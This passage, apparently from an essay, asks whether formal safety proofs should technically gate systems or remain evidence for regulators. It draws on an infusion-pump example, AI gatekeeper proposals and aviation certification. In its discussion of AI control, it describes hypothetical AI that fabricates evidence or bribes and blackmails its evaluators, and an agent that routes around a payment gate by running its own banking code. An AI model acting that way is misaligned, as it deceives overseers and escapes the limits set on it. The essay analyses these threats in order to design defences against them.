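# Should formal safety proofs bind the systems they describe, or remain documents for regulators?

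## What a safety proof says and what it means for it to bind

A formal safety proof is a mathematical argument that a system will never do some stated harmful thing, written in enough detail for a computer program to check every step. Engineers have produced such proofs for models of car controllers and for the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system. A manufacturer can file the proof with a regulator as part of the evidence that the product is safe. Or the manufacturer can build the proof into the product, so that software does not start, or a dose of medicine does not flow, unless a valid proof covers it.

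The second use has drawn interest from people worried about advanced AI. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed a law requiring providers of powerful computing hardware to make it refuse any code that lacks a proof of compliance with safety standards. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed a broader family of designs in which an AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee. Both proposals rely on safety proofs, which establish rather less than the word "proof" tends to suggest.

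### The parts of a proof

A safety proof needs a specification, which states precisely what a system must or must not do. The proof applies to a model, which is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, and never directly to the machine. An assumption is anything the proof takes as given, such as a working sensor or a maximum delay. A proof checker is a small program that accepts a proof only if each step follows the rules of logic. Dalrymple and colleagues use nearly the same division, with a safety specification, a world model and a verifier. By their definition, the guarantee holds only "with respect to the world model".

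For machines that combine software with physical motion, *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) writes the proved statement as A → [α\*]S. A is the set of starting conditions, and S is the safety condition. α is one round of the model, in which the controller acts and the physics then runs for a moment. Assumptions about how the physics behaves are part of α. The star means any number of rounds, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The whole formula means that if the starting conditions and the assumptions about the physics hold, the safety condition is never violated.

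Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe AI for CPS*, give the example of a car driving in a straight line towards a stationary obstacle. In each round, the controller either brakes with strength B or, if a test on the remaining distance permits it, accelerates. An unpredictable disturbance of at most d, which is smaller than B, also pushes on the car. Their specification requires the car to stay short of the obstacle through any number of rounds if the initial gap exceeds v²/(2(B − d)), where v is the car's initial speed. This is the car's stopping distance when the largest disturbance opposes the brakes throughout.

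If the car is on ice and the brakes deliver less than B, the theorem is still true, but the car may hit the obstacle, because the theorem only covers cases where its assumptions hold. The 2019 *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* makes the same point in general terms, that a proof applies to a real machine only to the extent that the model is adequate. Engineers cannot avoid this limit by assuming nothing, because no controller can guarantee that a car avoids an obstacle if its brakes may fail at any moment.

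Checking a proof is easier than finding one, just as confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 is easier than finding the factors of 8,051 by trial and error. Fulton and Platzer note that no general procedure can settle every safety claim about control programs and differential equations, so developers build the proofs through manual work and automated guesswork. A checker doesn't need to guess, because it only tests whether each line of the finished proof follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule.

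The checker's user therefore doesn't need to trust whoever wrote the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro rely heavily on this when they argue that a powerful AI system could write both a program and its safety proof, and that a simple checker that needs little computation could validate the proof whatever the AI's intentions. The argument is sound, but the checker confirms only that the theorem follows from the model and assumptions, so someone still has to make sure that the theorem is the right one.

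### A drug pump with an hourly limit

For example, a bedside pump might give pain relief on request. Each button press requests a 2-unit dose, and the patient must never receive more than 10 units in any hour. "Any hour" means any 60-minute period, whenever it starts. If it meant clock hours, the rule would allow five doses at 1:55 and five more at 2:05, a total of 20 units in ten minutes.

The controller stores the times of the last five doses. When the patient presses the button, it releases a dose only if the pump has given fewer than five so far, or if the clock shows that more than 60 minutes have passed since the fifth most recent dose. The model contains this rule, a correct clock, a memory that keeps the dose times intact, a motor that delivers exactly 2 units per release and nothing between releases, and a patient who may press the button at any time and as often as they like.

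The proof is short:

1. Suppose some stretch of 60 minutes contained more than 10 units. At 2 units each, that makes at least six doses.
2. Take six consecutive doses from that stretch. The first and the sixth lie at most 60 minutes apart.
3. When the controller released the sixth, the first was the fifth most recent dose. The controller therefore released the sixth only after the clock showed more than 60 minutes since the first.
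4. The clock is correct, so more than 60 minutes really had passed. That contradicts step 2, and no such stretch exists.

The proof rules out every overdose that any pattern of button presses could cause, including patterns that no tester would think of. Testing cannot provide the same assurance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says on its page *Infusion Pump Software Safety Research at FDA* that comprehensive system-level testing of software is beyond the state of the art for all but the simplest systems, and that a modern pump may contain more than 100,000 lines of code. The proof gives no protection, though, if a nurse loads the wrong concentration, or if 10 units an hour is too much for the patient. The second case is an error in the specification, which no proof checker can detect.

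Suppose next that the clock runs at twice its normal speed. The controller still waits for the clock to count more than 60 minutes, but this now takes only a little over 30 real minutes. A patient who keeps pressing can get five doses at once and five more half an hour later, for a total of 20 units within the hour. The proof is still logically valid, but step 4 relies on an assumption that is no longer true of this pump.

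If the clock instead jumps forward by an hour, the controller allows five extra doses immediately. If the clock freezes, the controller blocks every dose after the fifth. This satisfies the specification, which mentions only overdoses, but leaves the patient without pain relief. An engineer can also weaken the assumption about the clock by making the controller wait longer. If the clock may run up to 1 percent fast, a controller that waits for more than 60.6 minutes on the clock has still waited more than 60 real minutes, so the proof still holds.

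Such faults occur in hospitals. In April 2022, Smiths Medical began recalling its syringe pumps, including 118,055 in the United States, because of eight software problems. FDA's *Smiths Medical Recalls Certain Medfusion 3500 and 4000 Syringe Infusion Pumps* lists among the eight a circuit board fault that could make the internal clock fail, and attributes seven serious injuries and one death to the eight problems together. The invented pump also relies on intact memory, and the FDA's guidance for pump makers names corrupted dose records as a possible cause of excessive dosing.

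*Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software* (Kim, Ayoub and colleagues, 2011) is the closest real case to the example, and it shows how much a proof about a pump can leave out. Kim and colleagues started from an FDA reference model of a pain pump and 97 safety requirements. They translated the model into a network of state diagrams with a shared clock and ran UPPAAL, a model checker, which examines all the network's possible behaviours. (A model checker reports whether a requirement holds, with a counterexample if it doesn't, but need not produce a proof that a second program could check.) They could formalise and check 20 of the 97 requirements, and the model satisfied all 20. Another 23 could have been written in logic, but the model lacked the necessary detail. The remaining 54 could not be formalised, some because they were vague and others because they concerned matters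 outside the model.

Kim and colleagues assumed a correct clock in their model. On the actual pump, separate "glue code" supplied the platform's time to the software that a tool had generated from the model. The verification did not cover the glue code, and the team relied on testing for the assembled device.

### Two meanings of "binding"

A rule binds legally, as a speed limit does, when breaking it has consequences such as a fine, a recall, a lawsuit or the loss of a licence. People can still break it, and someone has to discover the breach. A rule binds technically when a component prevents the breach, as an engine governor does by limiting a car's speed.

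Tegmark and Omohundro draw the same distinction when they write that their systems would comply "not by fear of sanctions from a court" but because violation is provably impossible. "Impossible" needs a qualification, because technical binding holds only while everything it depends on works correctly: the checker, the component that blocks the operation, and the hardware beneath them. Engineers call these parts the trusted base. If a thief opens the pump and drives the motor from a battery, he bypasses the trusted base, and the proof no longer constrains what the pump does.

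A proof binds a system when a technical mechanism prevents any governed operation unless a valid proof covers it or the proof's assumptions are seen to hold. A statute might require every pump maker by law to install the mechanism that binds its pumps, much as Tegmark and Omohundro want a mandate on hardware providers.

### Five places for the pump's proof

The maker can put the proof in a file. The FDA's guidance *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), which is not legally enforceable, recommends that makers submit a safety case before marketing a pump. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the device is safe enough for its stated use. The overdose proof would be one item of evidence in it. The maker would need separate evidence that the clock is correct, and the FDA does ask makers to describe the real-time clock and the watchdog timer, a device that steps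 in when software stops responding. Reviewers may learn a great deal from the file, but submitting it does not change how the pump runs on the ward.

A regulator could go further and make the proof a legal condition of use. Hospitals could then be required to run only the software version the proof covers and to withdraw any pump whose clock fails inspection. An administrator who ignored the condition would risk a penalty, but the pump would keep dosing in the meantime.

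The third place is just before software runs. The pump's start-up program contains a proof checker. Each software update comes with its proof, and the start-up program rejects any update whose proof fails the check. Computer scientists use the term proof-carrying code for software that comes with its proof. The start-up program is a gate, a component that every governed operation must pass through and that can block the operation.

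That gate does not catch a bad clock, because the proof is valid whether or not the pump's clock is accurate. To catch one, the maker can add a runtime monitor, a component that watches the system in operation and intervenes when a stated condition fails. The pump might have a second, independent clock, which the monitor compares with the main clock before every dose. If the main clock has gained more than 1 percent on the second, the monitor stops all requested doses and sounds an alarm. Together with the 60.6-minute wait, this restores the guarantee as long as the second clock is accurate. The 2019 overview and Fulton and Platzer both describe ModelPlex, a method that derives such monitors from the verified model and proves them correct.

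A monitor has to run continuously because assumptions can fail gradually. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes a missile battery that failed to intercept an incoming Scud after more than 100 hours of continuous operation. A software problem made its tracking calculation less accurate the longer the battery ran, so an inspection at switch-on would have found very little wrong.

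Last, the maker can put a gate in front of each action. The gate lets the motor turn only if its own record of past doses shows that the new dose would keep the past hour's total within 10 units. Engineers prove once that any sequence of doses passing this test stays within the limit. The limit then holds however complicated the main controller is, and even if the controller is wrong. For an AI agent, meaning an AI model that acts through tools such as email, payments or code, the gate would check each message or transfer instead of each dose.

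Only the last three of these places bind technically. They also stop different things, as two faults in the example pump show.

| Where the proof stands | Someone loads altered software with no proof | The main clock starts to run at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| Filed document | It runs, and the file describes a different pump | Overdose possible |
| Legal condition of use | It runs, and somebody is in breach | Overdose possible, perhaps with a penalty later |
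| Check before software runs | It does not start | Overdose possible, since the proof still passes |
| Monitor on the clock | It runs, and overdose is possible | Doses on request stop |
| Check on each action | It runs, but the gate blocks doses over the limit | Overdose possible if the gate reads the same clock |

A maker worried about both faults must either combine two of the technical measures or give the last gate its own reliable clock.

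### Ordinary interlocks and neural networks

Pain pumps have long had parts that block doses. ECRI's *Patient-Controlled Analgesic Infusion Pumps* describes the lockout interval, typically a few minutes to an hour, during which the pump won't deliver another dose however often the patient presses the button. Kansas State University's *Open Patient-Controlled Analgesia Infusion Pump System Requirements* (2020), written for a mock pump to give researchers a realistic example, specifies a minimum time between doses and a block on any dose that would exceed the limit for a given period. It also describes an interlock that stops the pump when a patient's blood oxygen or breathing suggests an overdose.

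These devices prevent harm in the technical sense without a proof, and a working interlock protects a patient better than even an excellent proof that is only kept on file. But unless someone has supplied one, a lockout has no argument covering every sequence of events in a model, so gaps can survive until someone happens to find them. According to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall ICU Medical Plum* (2025), the maker's internal testing found a workflow that could bypass the Maximum Dose Limit alert on one of its pumps. Users who needed to change a patient's weight had to clear the program and enter it again. A year later, FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Plum Solo Precision IV Pump* (2026) recorded a related fault in another of the company's pumps, which under certain conditions might start delivery without showing a soft limit alert. An attempt to prove that no workflow skips the alert would have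 failed if the model included the faulty workflow.

Most methods for binding proofs constrain the output of a neural network, the kind of program that learns its behaviour from data and underlies most current AI, and leave its internals alone. These proofs are easy to confuse with proofs about the internals themselves. Tegmark and Omohundro consider the inner workings of language models "far too messy" for easy formal verification, and expect that future proved programs will generally not be neural networks.

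Fulton and Platzer describe a learning controller of this sort. Their proof treats the learning algorithm only as a function that chooses an action and another that updates the algorithm afterwards, so the theorem holds regardless of what happens inside either function. A monitor derived from the proof limits the choice to actions known to be safe. If the equations for the surroundings are accurate, the controller never enters an unsafe state, during learning or later. When observations stop fitting those equations, no action is known to be safe. The basic version of the algorithm then lets the learner pick any action, and the guarantee no longer holds.

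## The argument for binding proofs and the views against it

George Necula presented proof-carrying code at a programming-languages conference in 1997. In 2023, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed it to a US Senate subcommittee as a defence against dangerous AI.

*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, from July 2023, considers people who would deliberately deploy unsafe AI. Russell thought policing the spread of software "essentially impossible". But only a few companies make high-end chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars, so governments might be able to require that the hardware check every program before running it. At first the check could look for the digital signature of an authorised producer. But a signature only shows who vouches for a program, and somebody has to decide who may sign. Russell called it more robust for each program to carry its own proof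 of safety, which would also avoid "cumbersome and potentially restrictive licensing authorities". Computers would then "run nothing unless it's known to be safe", whereas today they run anything that isn't known to be malicious.

Russell admitted that the switch would be a huge undertaking. In the same testimony, he asked for licences for AI providers and a new federal agency. He expected provably safe AI only "eventually", and wanted regulation and a culture of safety until then.

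Five months later, in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), Russell told another Senate forum that developers, like makers of medicines and aircraft, should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe before release. At a minimum, they should supply proofs that a system will not copy itself, break into other computers, divulge classified information or defame real people. Regulators would remove a system from the market if it did any of these things, and might also impose fines. Russell therefore supported both uses of a proof, and the December statement refers back to his hardware proposal.

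Tegmark and Omohundro's paper, published between Russell's two statements, applied the idea to physical devices as well as software. In what they call a provable contract, secure hardware checks that an action complies with a formal rule before the device can perform it. They imagine terrorists who use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make it and spread it by drone. The design software, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each need a safety proof before operating, so the plot could fail at any of these steps. Tegmark and Omohundro would protect nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, and then GPUs, the chips that run most advanced AI.

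Tegmark and Omohundro compare their scheme to drug approval. A company has to satisfy government-appointed experts before it can sell a drug, and an AI developer would likewise have to meet standards agreed by society, except that enforcement would be "fully automated". Experts judge each drug individually, whereas under this scheme people would set the standard in advance and hardware would apply it to every case. They want enforcement automated because they expect advanced AI to be able to fabricate evidence and to persuade, bribe or blackmail its evaluators.

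Tegmark and Omohundro also argue from logic that only a proof can ensure safety. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that holds in every situation satisfying a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so they infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the proof. A device with only 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a safe device might have no safety proof much shorter than a list of those states. So the lack of a known proof doesn't show that a system is unsafe.

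Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro co-authored the 2024 paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, so the three proposals are not independent. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of sufficiently risky AI to bear the burden of showing that it is safe, with quantitative guarantees. They point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4 percent per decade. The guarantee can be a proof, a limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a limit. Their definition requires an AI system to have such a guarantee but doesn't require a mechanism that stops a system without one, so a developer could meet it by filing a certificate with a regulator. The paper therefore supports having proofs more than it supports making them binding.

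### The Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple had already designed a gate. In early 2024 he launched a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research. The founding document, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), describes a "gatekeeper" that works as follows:

1. AI models help experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a safety specification. Teams of people audit both.
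2. Another AI model searches for a proof that the system awaiting deployment will keep the probability of harm below a set limit, under every plausible starting condition.
3. A proof checker, itself formally verified, tests the result. The developer deploys the system only if the proof passes.

One sample specification allows a probability of less than 1 in 10,000 that the AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. The comparison with doing nothing keeps the controller from being blamed for accidents that would have happened anyway, but it also means that a controller satisfies the specification if it does nothing to stop a preventable accident.

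Dalrymple hoped that the programme would help produce a worldwide scientific consensus. In his simplified game-theoretic model, rival developers of advanced AI could agree to use it only behind such guarantees, and none would gain by defecting. For this to hold, the arrangement had to make powerful AI safe to release within 15 years and meanwhile deliver more than 5 percent of the economic value of unconstrained AI.

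AI then advanced faster than Dalrymple had expected. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, he explained why the agency had abandoned an £18 million competition to develop the machine-learning part of the gatekeeper. He thought every applicant would probably fail, and he expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the needed capabilities anyway. ARIA also dropped a second round of projects on physical systems. According to the programme's main page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, one reason was that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses had become openly available, when ARIA had hypothesised that it might not. That is a serious problem for any gatekeeper, because controlling approved deployments doesn't stop people from downloading a model and running it elsewhere.

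Nora Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he has become an adviser. Her revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become "less likely" and turns to making society more resilient. By late 2026 the £59 million programme had committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. A separate funding page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, invites teams to build critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. A specialist partner then attacks the software. The programme ends in late 2027.

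ARIA dropped the idea of making the gatekeeper a worldwide rule before anyone had tried it at scale, so the programme's history is evidence more about politics and timing than about whether the mechanism works. Some of the remaining work still concerns binding proofs. Dalrymple's favoured demonstration in 2025 was a formally verified firewall to control which network traffic passes between power grids, water systems and similar infrastructure. Ammann's plan also covers proofs as documents for regulators, since it mentions a regulator accepting a manufacturer's safety case.

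### Six premises

The case for binding a proof to a system rests on six premises:

1. Filing a proof does not make the system conform to it.
2. Machines can check proofs cheaply and reliably.
3. Engineers can keep the proof's assumptions true in operation, or detect when they fail.
4. The check can stand where every governed effect must pass, on the system that is actually running.
5. What the proof establishes is close enough to what people want to protect.
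6. Blocking an unproved action does less harm than allowing it, and someone with proper authority can change the rule.

If all six premises hold for a particular system and rule, the system's maker should make the proof binding. The answer can differ between rules on the same machine. A pain pump's hourly limit may satisfy every premise, while the rule "the pump never harms the patient" fails several.

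The premise about filing is the easiest to accept, but it implies only that something other than the document must constrain the system, and that could be an inspector or a court. The premise also matters little for a machine that can't change. If a metal stop limits how far a valve opens, a proof about the stop's shape stays true for as long as the metal lasts. But if software is updated every month, any update could make a proof about it false.

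The claim that proofs can be checked with little computation is well supported. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for the Metamath proof language that is only 300 lines long and whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. How fast a check must be depends on where it is used. A start-up program can take a minute to check an update, but a car's brakes can't wait that long, so engineers who want to check each action usually do the hard proof in advance and leave a quick comparison for the moment of use. If checking a proof took experts several months, the proof could not serve as an automatic gate and would have to go to those experts as evidence.

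Finding proofs is a separate problem, but if few programs had them, a computer that ran only proved software would run almost nothing. Tegmark and Omohundro conceded in 2023 that no AI was yet powerful enough to verify code automatically on the scale they needed. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the company's AI model Claude has now proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. This makes a gate on software much more practical than it was when Russell testified, at least for such properties.

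Engineers can secure the assumptions behind some proofs much more easily than those behind others. A proof that a program never writes outside its own memory depends on little more than a working processor, while a proof that a car never hits a pedestrian depends on assumptions about brakes, road surfaces and how fast people can run. If engineers can neither secure nor monitor the assumptions about the road, they can still make the memory claim binding, but should offer the pedestrian claim only as evidence.

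Premise 4 fails if there is a way around the gate. Suppose a gate checks every payment that an AI agent makes with its payment tool, but the agent can also run any code, including code that logs in to a bank. The proof then supports only the claim that the agent never exceeds the limit through the payment tool. This may still be useful, but other measures must cover the remaining routes. The premise also fails if the proof is about a different version of the system. Ammann writes that outsiders need good reason to trust that a proof "actually pertains to the system in question".

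Premise 5 is the hardest to satisfy for general-purpose AI. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that it is easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, and much harder to specify "don't drive humanity extinct". Russell told the Senate in July 2023 that nobody knew how to write a useful criterion that would prohibit exactly those AI systems that threaten human survival. He called the basic requirements he proposed necessary but not sufficient for safety. If a proof covers only part of what people care about, the maker can bind that part as a minimum and seek other evidence for the rest. However, the gate will reliably enforce a rule even if the rule is wrong.

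The last premise combines a question about harm with one about authority. A pump that stops giving doses on request leaves a patient in pain, but a flight controller that stops in mid-air kills everyone on board. Where stopping is dangerous, engineers can have the gate hand over to a simple, trusted fallback controller when a monitor rejects the main one, or have the monitor only raise an alarm. An attacker can also exploit a protective mechanism. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that hardware might disable itself when it detects tampering, and acknowledge that someone could trigger this on purpose to put a device out of action.

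Dalrymple and colleagues say that collective deliberation should ideally set the limits on risk, and Tegmark and Omohundro propose secure hardware that would control who may change the rules and how. Without some legitimate way to change a rule, a binding proof gives lasting power to whoever wrote the rule. That would be a good reason to leave the final decision with a regulator or a court, even if the gate worked perfectly.

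If only the first two premises hold, a regulator should ask for machine-checkable proofs and run the checker itself. The proof would still be a document, but the regulator would no longer need to take the developer's word that it is valid. If the first four hold and the last two don't, engineers can make the proof binding but shouldn't.

### The case for keeping proofs as evidence

One rival view is that a proof should inform an expert's decision but never replace it. Its defenders can accept that the proof is valid and still object that a decision about safety must consider more than a theorem covers.

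A gate could enforce the 20 safety requirements that Kim and colleagues managed to check for the pump they studied, but someone would still have to judge the other 77 and weigh everything together. An expert can reject a pump because nurses can't hear its alarm on a noisy ward, even if its overdose proof is flawless. An expert can also approve an urgent repair to a dangerous fault before anyone has proved the new code correct, whereas a strict gate would block it.

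Expert judgement may become more important as proofs become easier to produce. Ammann argues that as proof search scales up, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people need to understand and audit carefully. A checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem was worth proving. Developers would also have an incentive to prove that their system meets the easiest specification the gate accepts, while a reviewer can ask why they didn't attempt a harder one.

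Dalrymple and colleagues accept guarantees that rest on tests, experiments or a mixture of tests and theory, so much of the evidence isn't a proof. Someone has to decide whether the test conditions were similar enough to the conditions of use, which a proof checker can't do.

The main reply, from Tegmark and Omohundro, is that people can be deceived or corrupted. This reply is strong when a highly capable AI system produces the evidence for its own safety, and much weaker when an ordinary manufacturer submits a pump design. Experts also judge a system at a particular time, and it may change the following week. Keeping proofs as evidence therefore works best for systems that change slowly and whose makers are not trying to mislead the reviewers.

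### The case for binding the operator through law

Others agree that a document is not enough, but would have the law bind the operator instead of the system. The operator would have to maintain a safety case, revise it whenever the system or the evidence changes, and stop running the system when the safety case no longer holds. The safety case could include a proof.

A legal duty has the advantage that it can cover the whole organisation. Patients come to harm when a nurse loads the wrong concentration, a hospital skips maintenance, or staff get used to ignoring alarms, and a gate on the motor can't prevent most of this. The law can also give an injured patient someone to sue.

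A safety case can also allow for changes nobody anticipated. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that has covered a million miles without a test driver intervening. Other drivers may then get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them, in which case the old safety record no longer predicts future safety, even though nothing in the car has broken. A runtime monitor would catch the change only if its designers had thought to measure it, but an operator with a duty to study near misses has a reasonable chance of noticing.

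Law is also easier to correct. A court can make an exception for an unusual case, and a legislature can amend a bad rule without replacing the hardware in millions of devices. This approach also does not have to wait for the new generation of computers that Russell's plan requires, or for the international consensus that ARIA no longer expects in time.

But penalties come after the breach, so they help little if the harm is irreversible, and they work only on operators the authorities can find. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a powerful language model that Meta shared with academic researchers in 2023. It leaked within a week, after which anyone with suitable hardware could run it. A legal duty to keep a safety case up to date has little effect on an anonymous user with a downloaded model. A check in the hardware would stop that user, as long as no unchecked hardware was available.

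Supporters of binding proofs also need the law, because chipmakers are unlikely to build machines that reject most existing software unless they are required to. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan includes a mandate on hardware providers. An operator's safety case can in turn cite a gate or a monitor as evidence that the system is safe. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what the law should demand. For the pain pump, a statute could require a gate on the motor of every pump sold, or it could hold makers and hospitals to the limit of 10 units an hour and let them show how they meet it.

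## Proofs and safety arguments as documents for regulators

Airbus has used formal proofs as evidence for the approval of aircraft software since 2002, but no airliner checks those proofs before take-off. Civil aviation is therefore a good test of the premise that filing a proof does not make the system conform to it.

### How a proof earns credit in aviation

Makers of airliner software usually get it approved by following a standard called DO-178C, which sets objectives and leaves the methods fairly open. Developers break the system's requirements down into high-level software requirements, and then into low-level requirements, which may concern a single function. From these they write the source code and produce the executable code that runs on the aircraft. At each stage they must show that the result satisfies the stage before. Work that the authorities accept towards one of the standard's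 objectives earns certification credit.

The previous version of the standard recognised only testing for executable code. Developers ran the code on normal and abnormal inputs, then measured whether the tests had exercised every part of it. This is expensive, and *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that some projects spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development work.

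RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), known as DO-333, allows proofs to replace some of these tests. Measuring how much code the tests have exercised makes no sense for a proof, so developers have to meet four other objectives:

1. The proof covers each requirement completely, and someone has verified every assumption behind it.
2. The requirements specify an output for every input condition.
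3. No output of the code depends on an input that the design doesn't mention.
4. Reviewers have looked for code that serves no requirement.

Developers must also show that whatever they proved about the source code still holds after a compiler has translated it into executable code.

Airbus replaced some unit tests, which check one function at a time, with proofs. Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues describe the older process in *Formalise to automate*. Engineers worked out test inputs and expected outputs by hand from informal descriptions, ran the tests on the aircraft's hardware, and had colleagues review everything. In a "unit proof", an engineer instead writes the function's requirements in logic, as conditions that hold before it runs and conditions that must hold afterwards. A tool then tries to prove that the code meets them. Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof replaced some testing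 of critical software on the A380, A350 and A400M. Airbus began before DO-333 existed and had to agree the method with the authorities as an alternative to the existing standard.

Brahmi and colleagues present a function that tells the rest of the software whether a data transfer has finished. It must read a hardware status register exactly once. If the "busy" bit is set, it must return "busy". If the busy bit is clear but the error bit is set, it must return "error", and otherwise "OK". The register has 32 bits, so it has more than four billion possible settings. A tester would try a few of them, whereas the tool proved the function correct for all of them without human help. Brahmi and colleagues say unit proof can handle about 90 percent of the code, and about 90 percent of those proofs are automatic once engineers have supplied some facts about the loops. Airbus tests the remaining code.

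Unit proof still leaves much for people to do. Someone has to decide whether "busy" should take priority over "error". Brown, Delseny and colleagues point out in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* that a reviewer must also confirm that the logical formula matches the requirement in ordinary language, and that proving every requirement doesn't guarantee that none was forgotten. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues acknowledge in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* that because each proof covers a single function, it can miss a case where one function misinterprets what another provides. Airbus therefore still tests the assembled software, including its timing and its behaviour on real hardware.

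Procedure and law tie the proof to the aircraft. Developers keep track of which version they verified, the authority approves that version, and airlines must fly what it approved. This has worked well. Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that, since the standard was introduced in 1992, nobody had died because software failed to implement its requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, similarly found no modern aircraft accident caused by a failure of verification, even though the industry relies mainly on code reviews, static analysis and tests, with very little formal proof.

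The premise is still true, since engineers and inspectors made the aircraft match the paperwork. But aviation shows that a system can conform for decades without a technical mechanism to enforce the proof. Aviation has few manufacturers, all easy to find, and it can ground a fleet. Other industries may lack these advantages.

### What a safety case adds

Bloomfield and Rushby trace modern aircraft failures to unsafe requirements that the software correctly implemented. A safety case has to address this problem too. Their *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) describes how a safety case is structured. A main claim, such as "this system is safe enough for this use", rests on smaller claims, which rest on still smaller ones or on evidence. The argument explains why each group of smaller claims is enough to establish the one above.

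For the pain pump, the main claim might be that the pump will not give patients on a particular ward an overdose. That claim depends on at least four smaller ones: the controller never releases more than 10 units in an hour, the clock is accurate, nurses load the right concentration, and 10 units an hour is safe for these patients. The overdose proof establishes the first, and the others need clock tests, observation of nurses at work and clinical data. An assessor may notice a missing fifth claim, because some patients on the ward also receive sedatives that make the same dose more dangerous.

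A proof checker can't detect that a safety argument is missing a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish verification, which can in principle be perfectly accurate, from validation, which means judging whether meeting the requirements would make the system safe in its surroundings. Validation takes experience and imagination. If engineers add a fire-suppression system to an electronics bay, for example, someone has to ask what happens when the suppression system fails.

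Bloomfield and Rushby apply this criticism to the proposal by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues for AI with quantitative safety guarantees. They divide the engineering of critical systems into eight steps and find that the proposal covers only three: describing the environment, writing safety requirements and verifying the system. It leaves out the search for hazards, the validation of the requirements and the overall safety case, which they consider the most difficult and failure-prone parts. They allow that the proposal may include these steps implicitly. ARIA's original plan did have teams of people audit the model and the specification, which would be a form of validation, but the audit would have needed at least as much attention as the proof.

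### The 737 MAX

MCAS was part of the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal tail, or stabiliser, to push the nose down. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor on each aircraft activated MCAS soon after take-off. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

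Boeing designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed and later extended it to slower flight. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), which quotes the official inquiry into the first crash, reports that Boeing raised the limit on MCAS's movement of the stabiliser from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, far more than the original safety assessment specified. Boeing did not update the assessment in time for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to reconsider the risk.

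A team from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries and regions reached a similar conclusion in JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Boeing had not updated the certification plans and some of the safety documents to describe MCAS's extension to slower flight. The team concluded that the FAA's technical staff could not have learned from the filed documents which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser. Descriptions of MCAS were scattered across several documents, and some safety information arrived too late to influence the design.

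A simple program could have detected that the limit was 2.5 degrees in the flight software but 0.6 in the safety assessment. If approval had depended on a match, Boeing would have had to revise the assessment or reverse the change. However, the program couldn't have determined whether 2.5 degrees was safe, and the revised assessment might have repeated a bad assumption. JATR found that Boeing expected pilots to respond to a malfunction within four seconds. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would have moved the stabiliser only a little over one degree in that time, and it took about nine seconds to move it the full 2.5 degrees.

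Enforcing the old limit of 0.6 degrees per activation in flight would have helped, but an effective gate would have had to limit the total movement. If the false reading persisted, MCAS could activate again five seconds after the pilot released the trim switch (FAA, 2020). Each activation moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount from its current position, so several 0.6-degree movements could still add up if the pilots didn't fully reverse them.

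A runtime monitor could have caught the fault by comparing the aircraft's two sensors, but MCAS used only one. After the crashes, Boeing changed the software to use both and to prevent a bad reading from activating MCAS. The new version activates only once each time the nose rises too far, and always leaves the pilots enough control to recover. Another monitor compares the two flight computers and stops erroneous stabiliser commands.

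The FAA's first remedy had been a document, an emergency directive issued nine days after the first crash that required crews to follow a revised procedure if the stabiliser moved on its own. The FAA meant this as an interim measure, and the second aircraft crashed four months later. The FAA then decided that safe flight after such a failure must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. This strongly supports the premise, although a monitor would have required someone to recognise the danger of a single faulty sensor before the aircraft entered service. A formal proof that the software met its specification would not have revealed that danger, because the specification itself was flawed.

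### The RAF Nimrod

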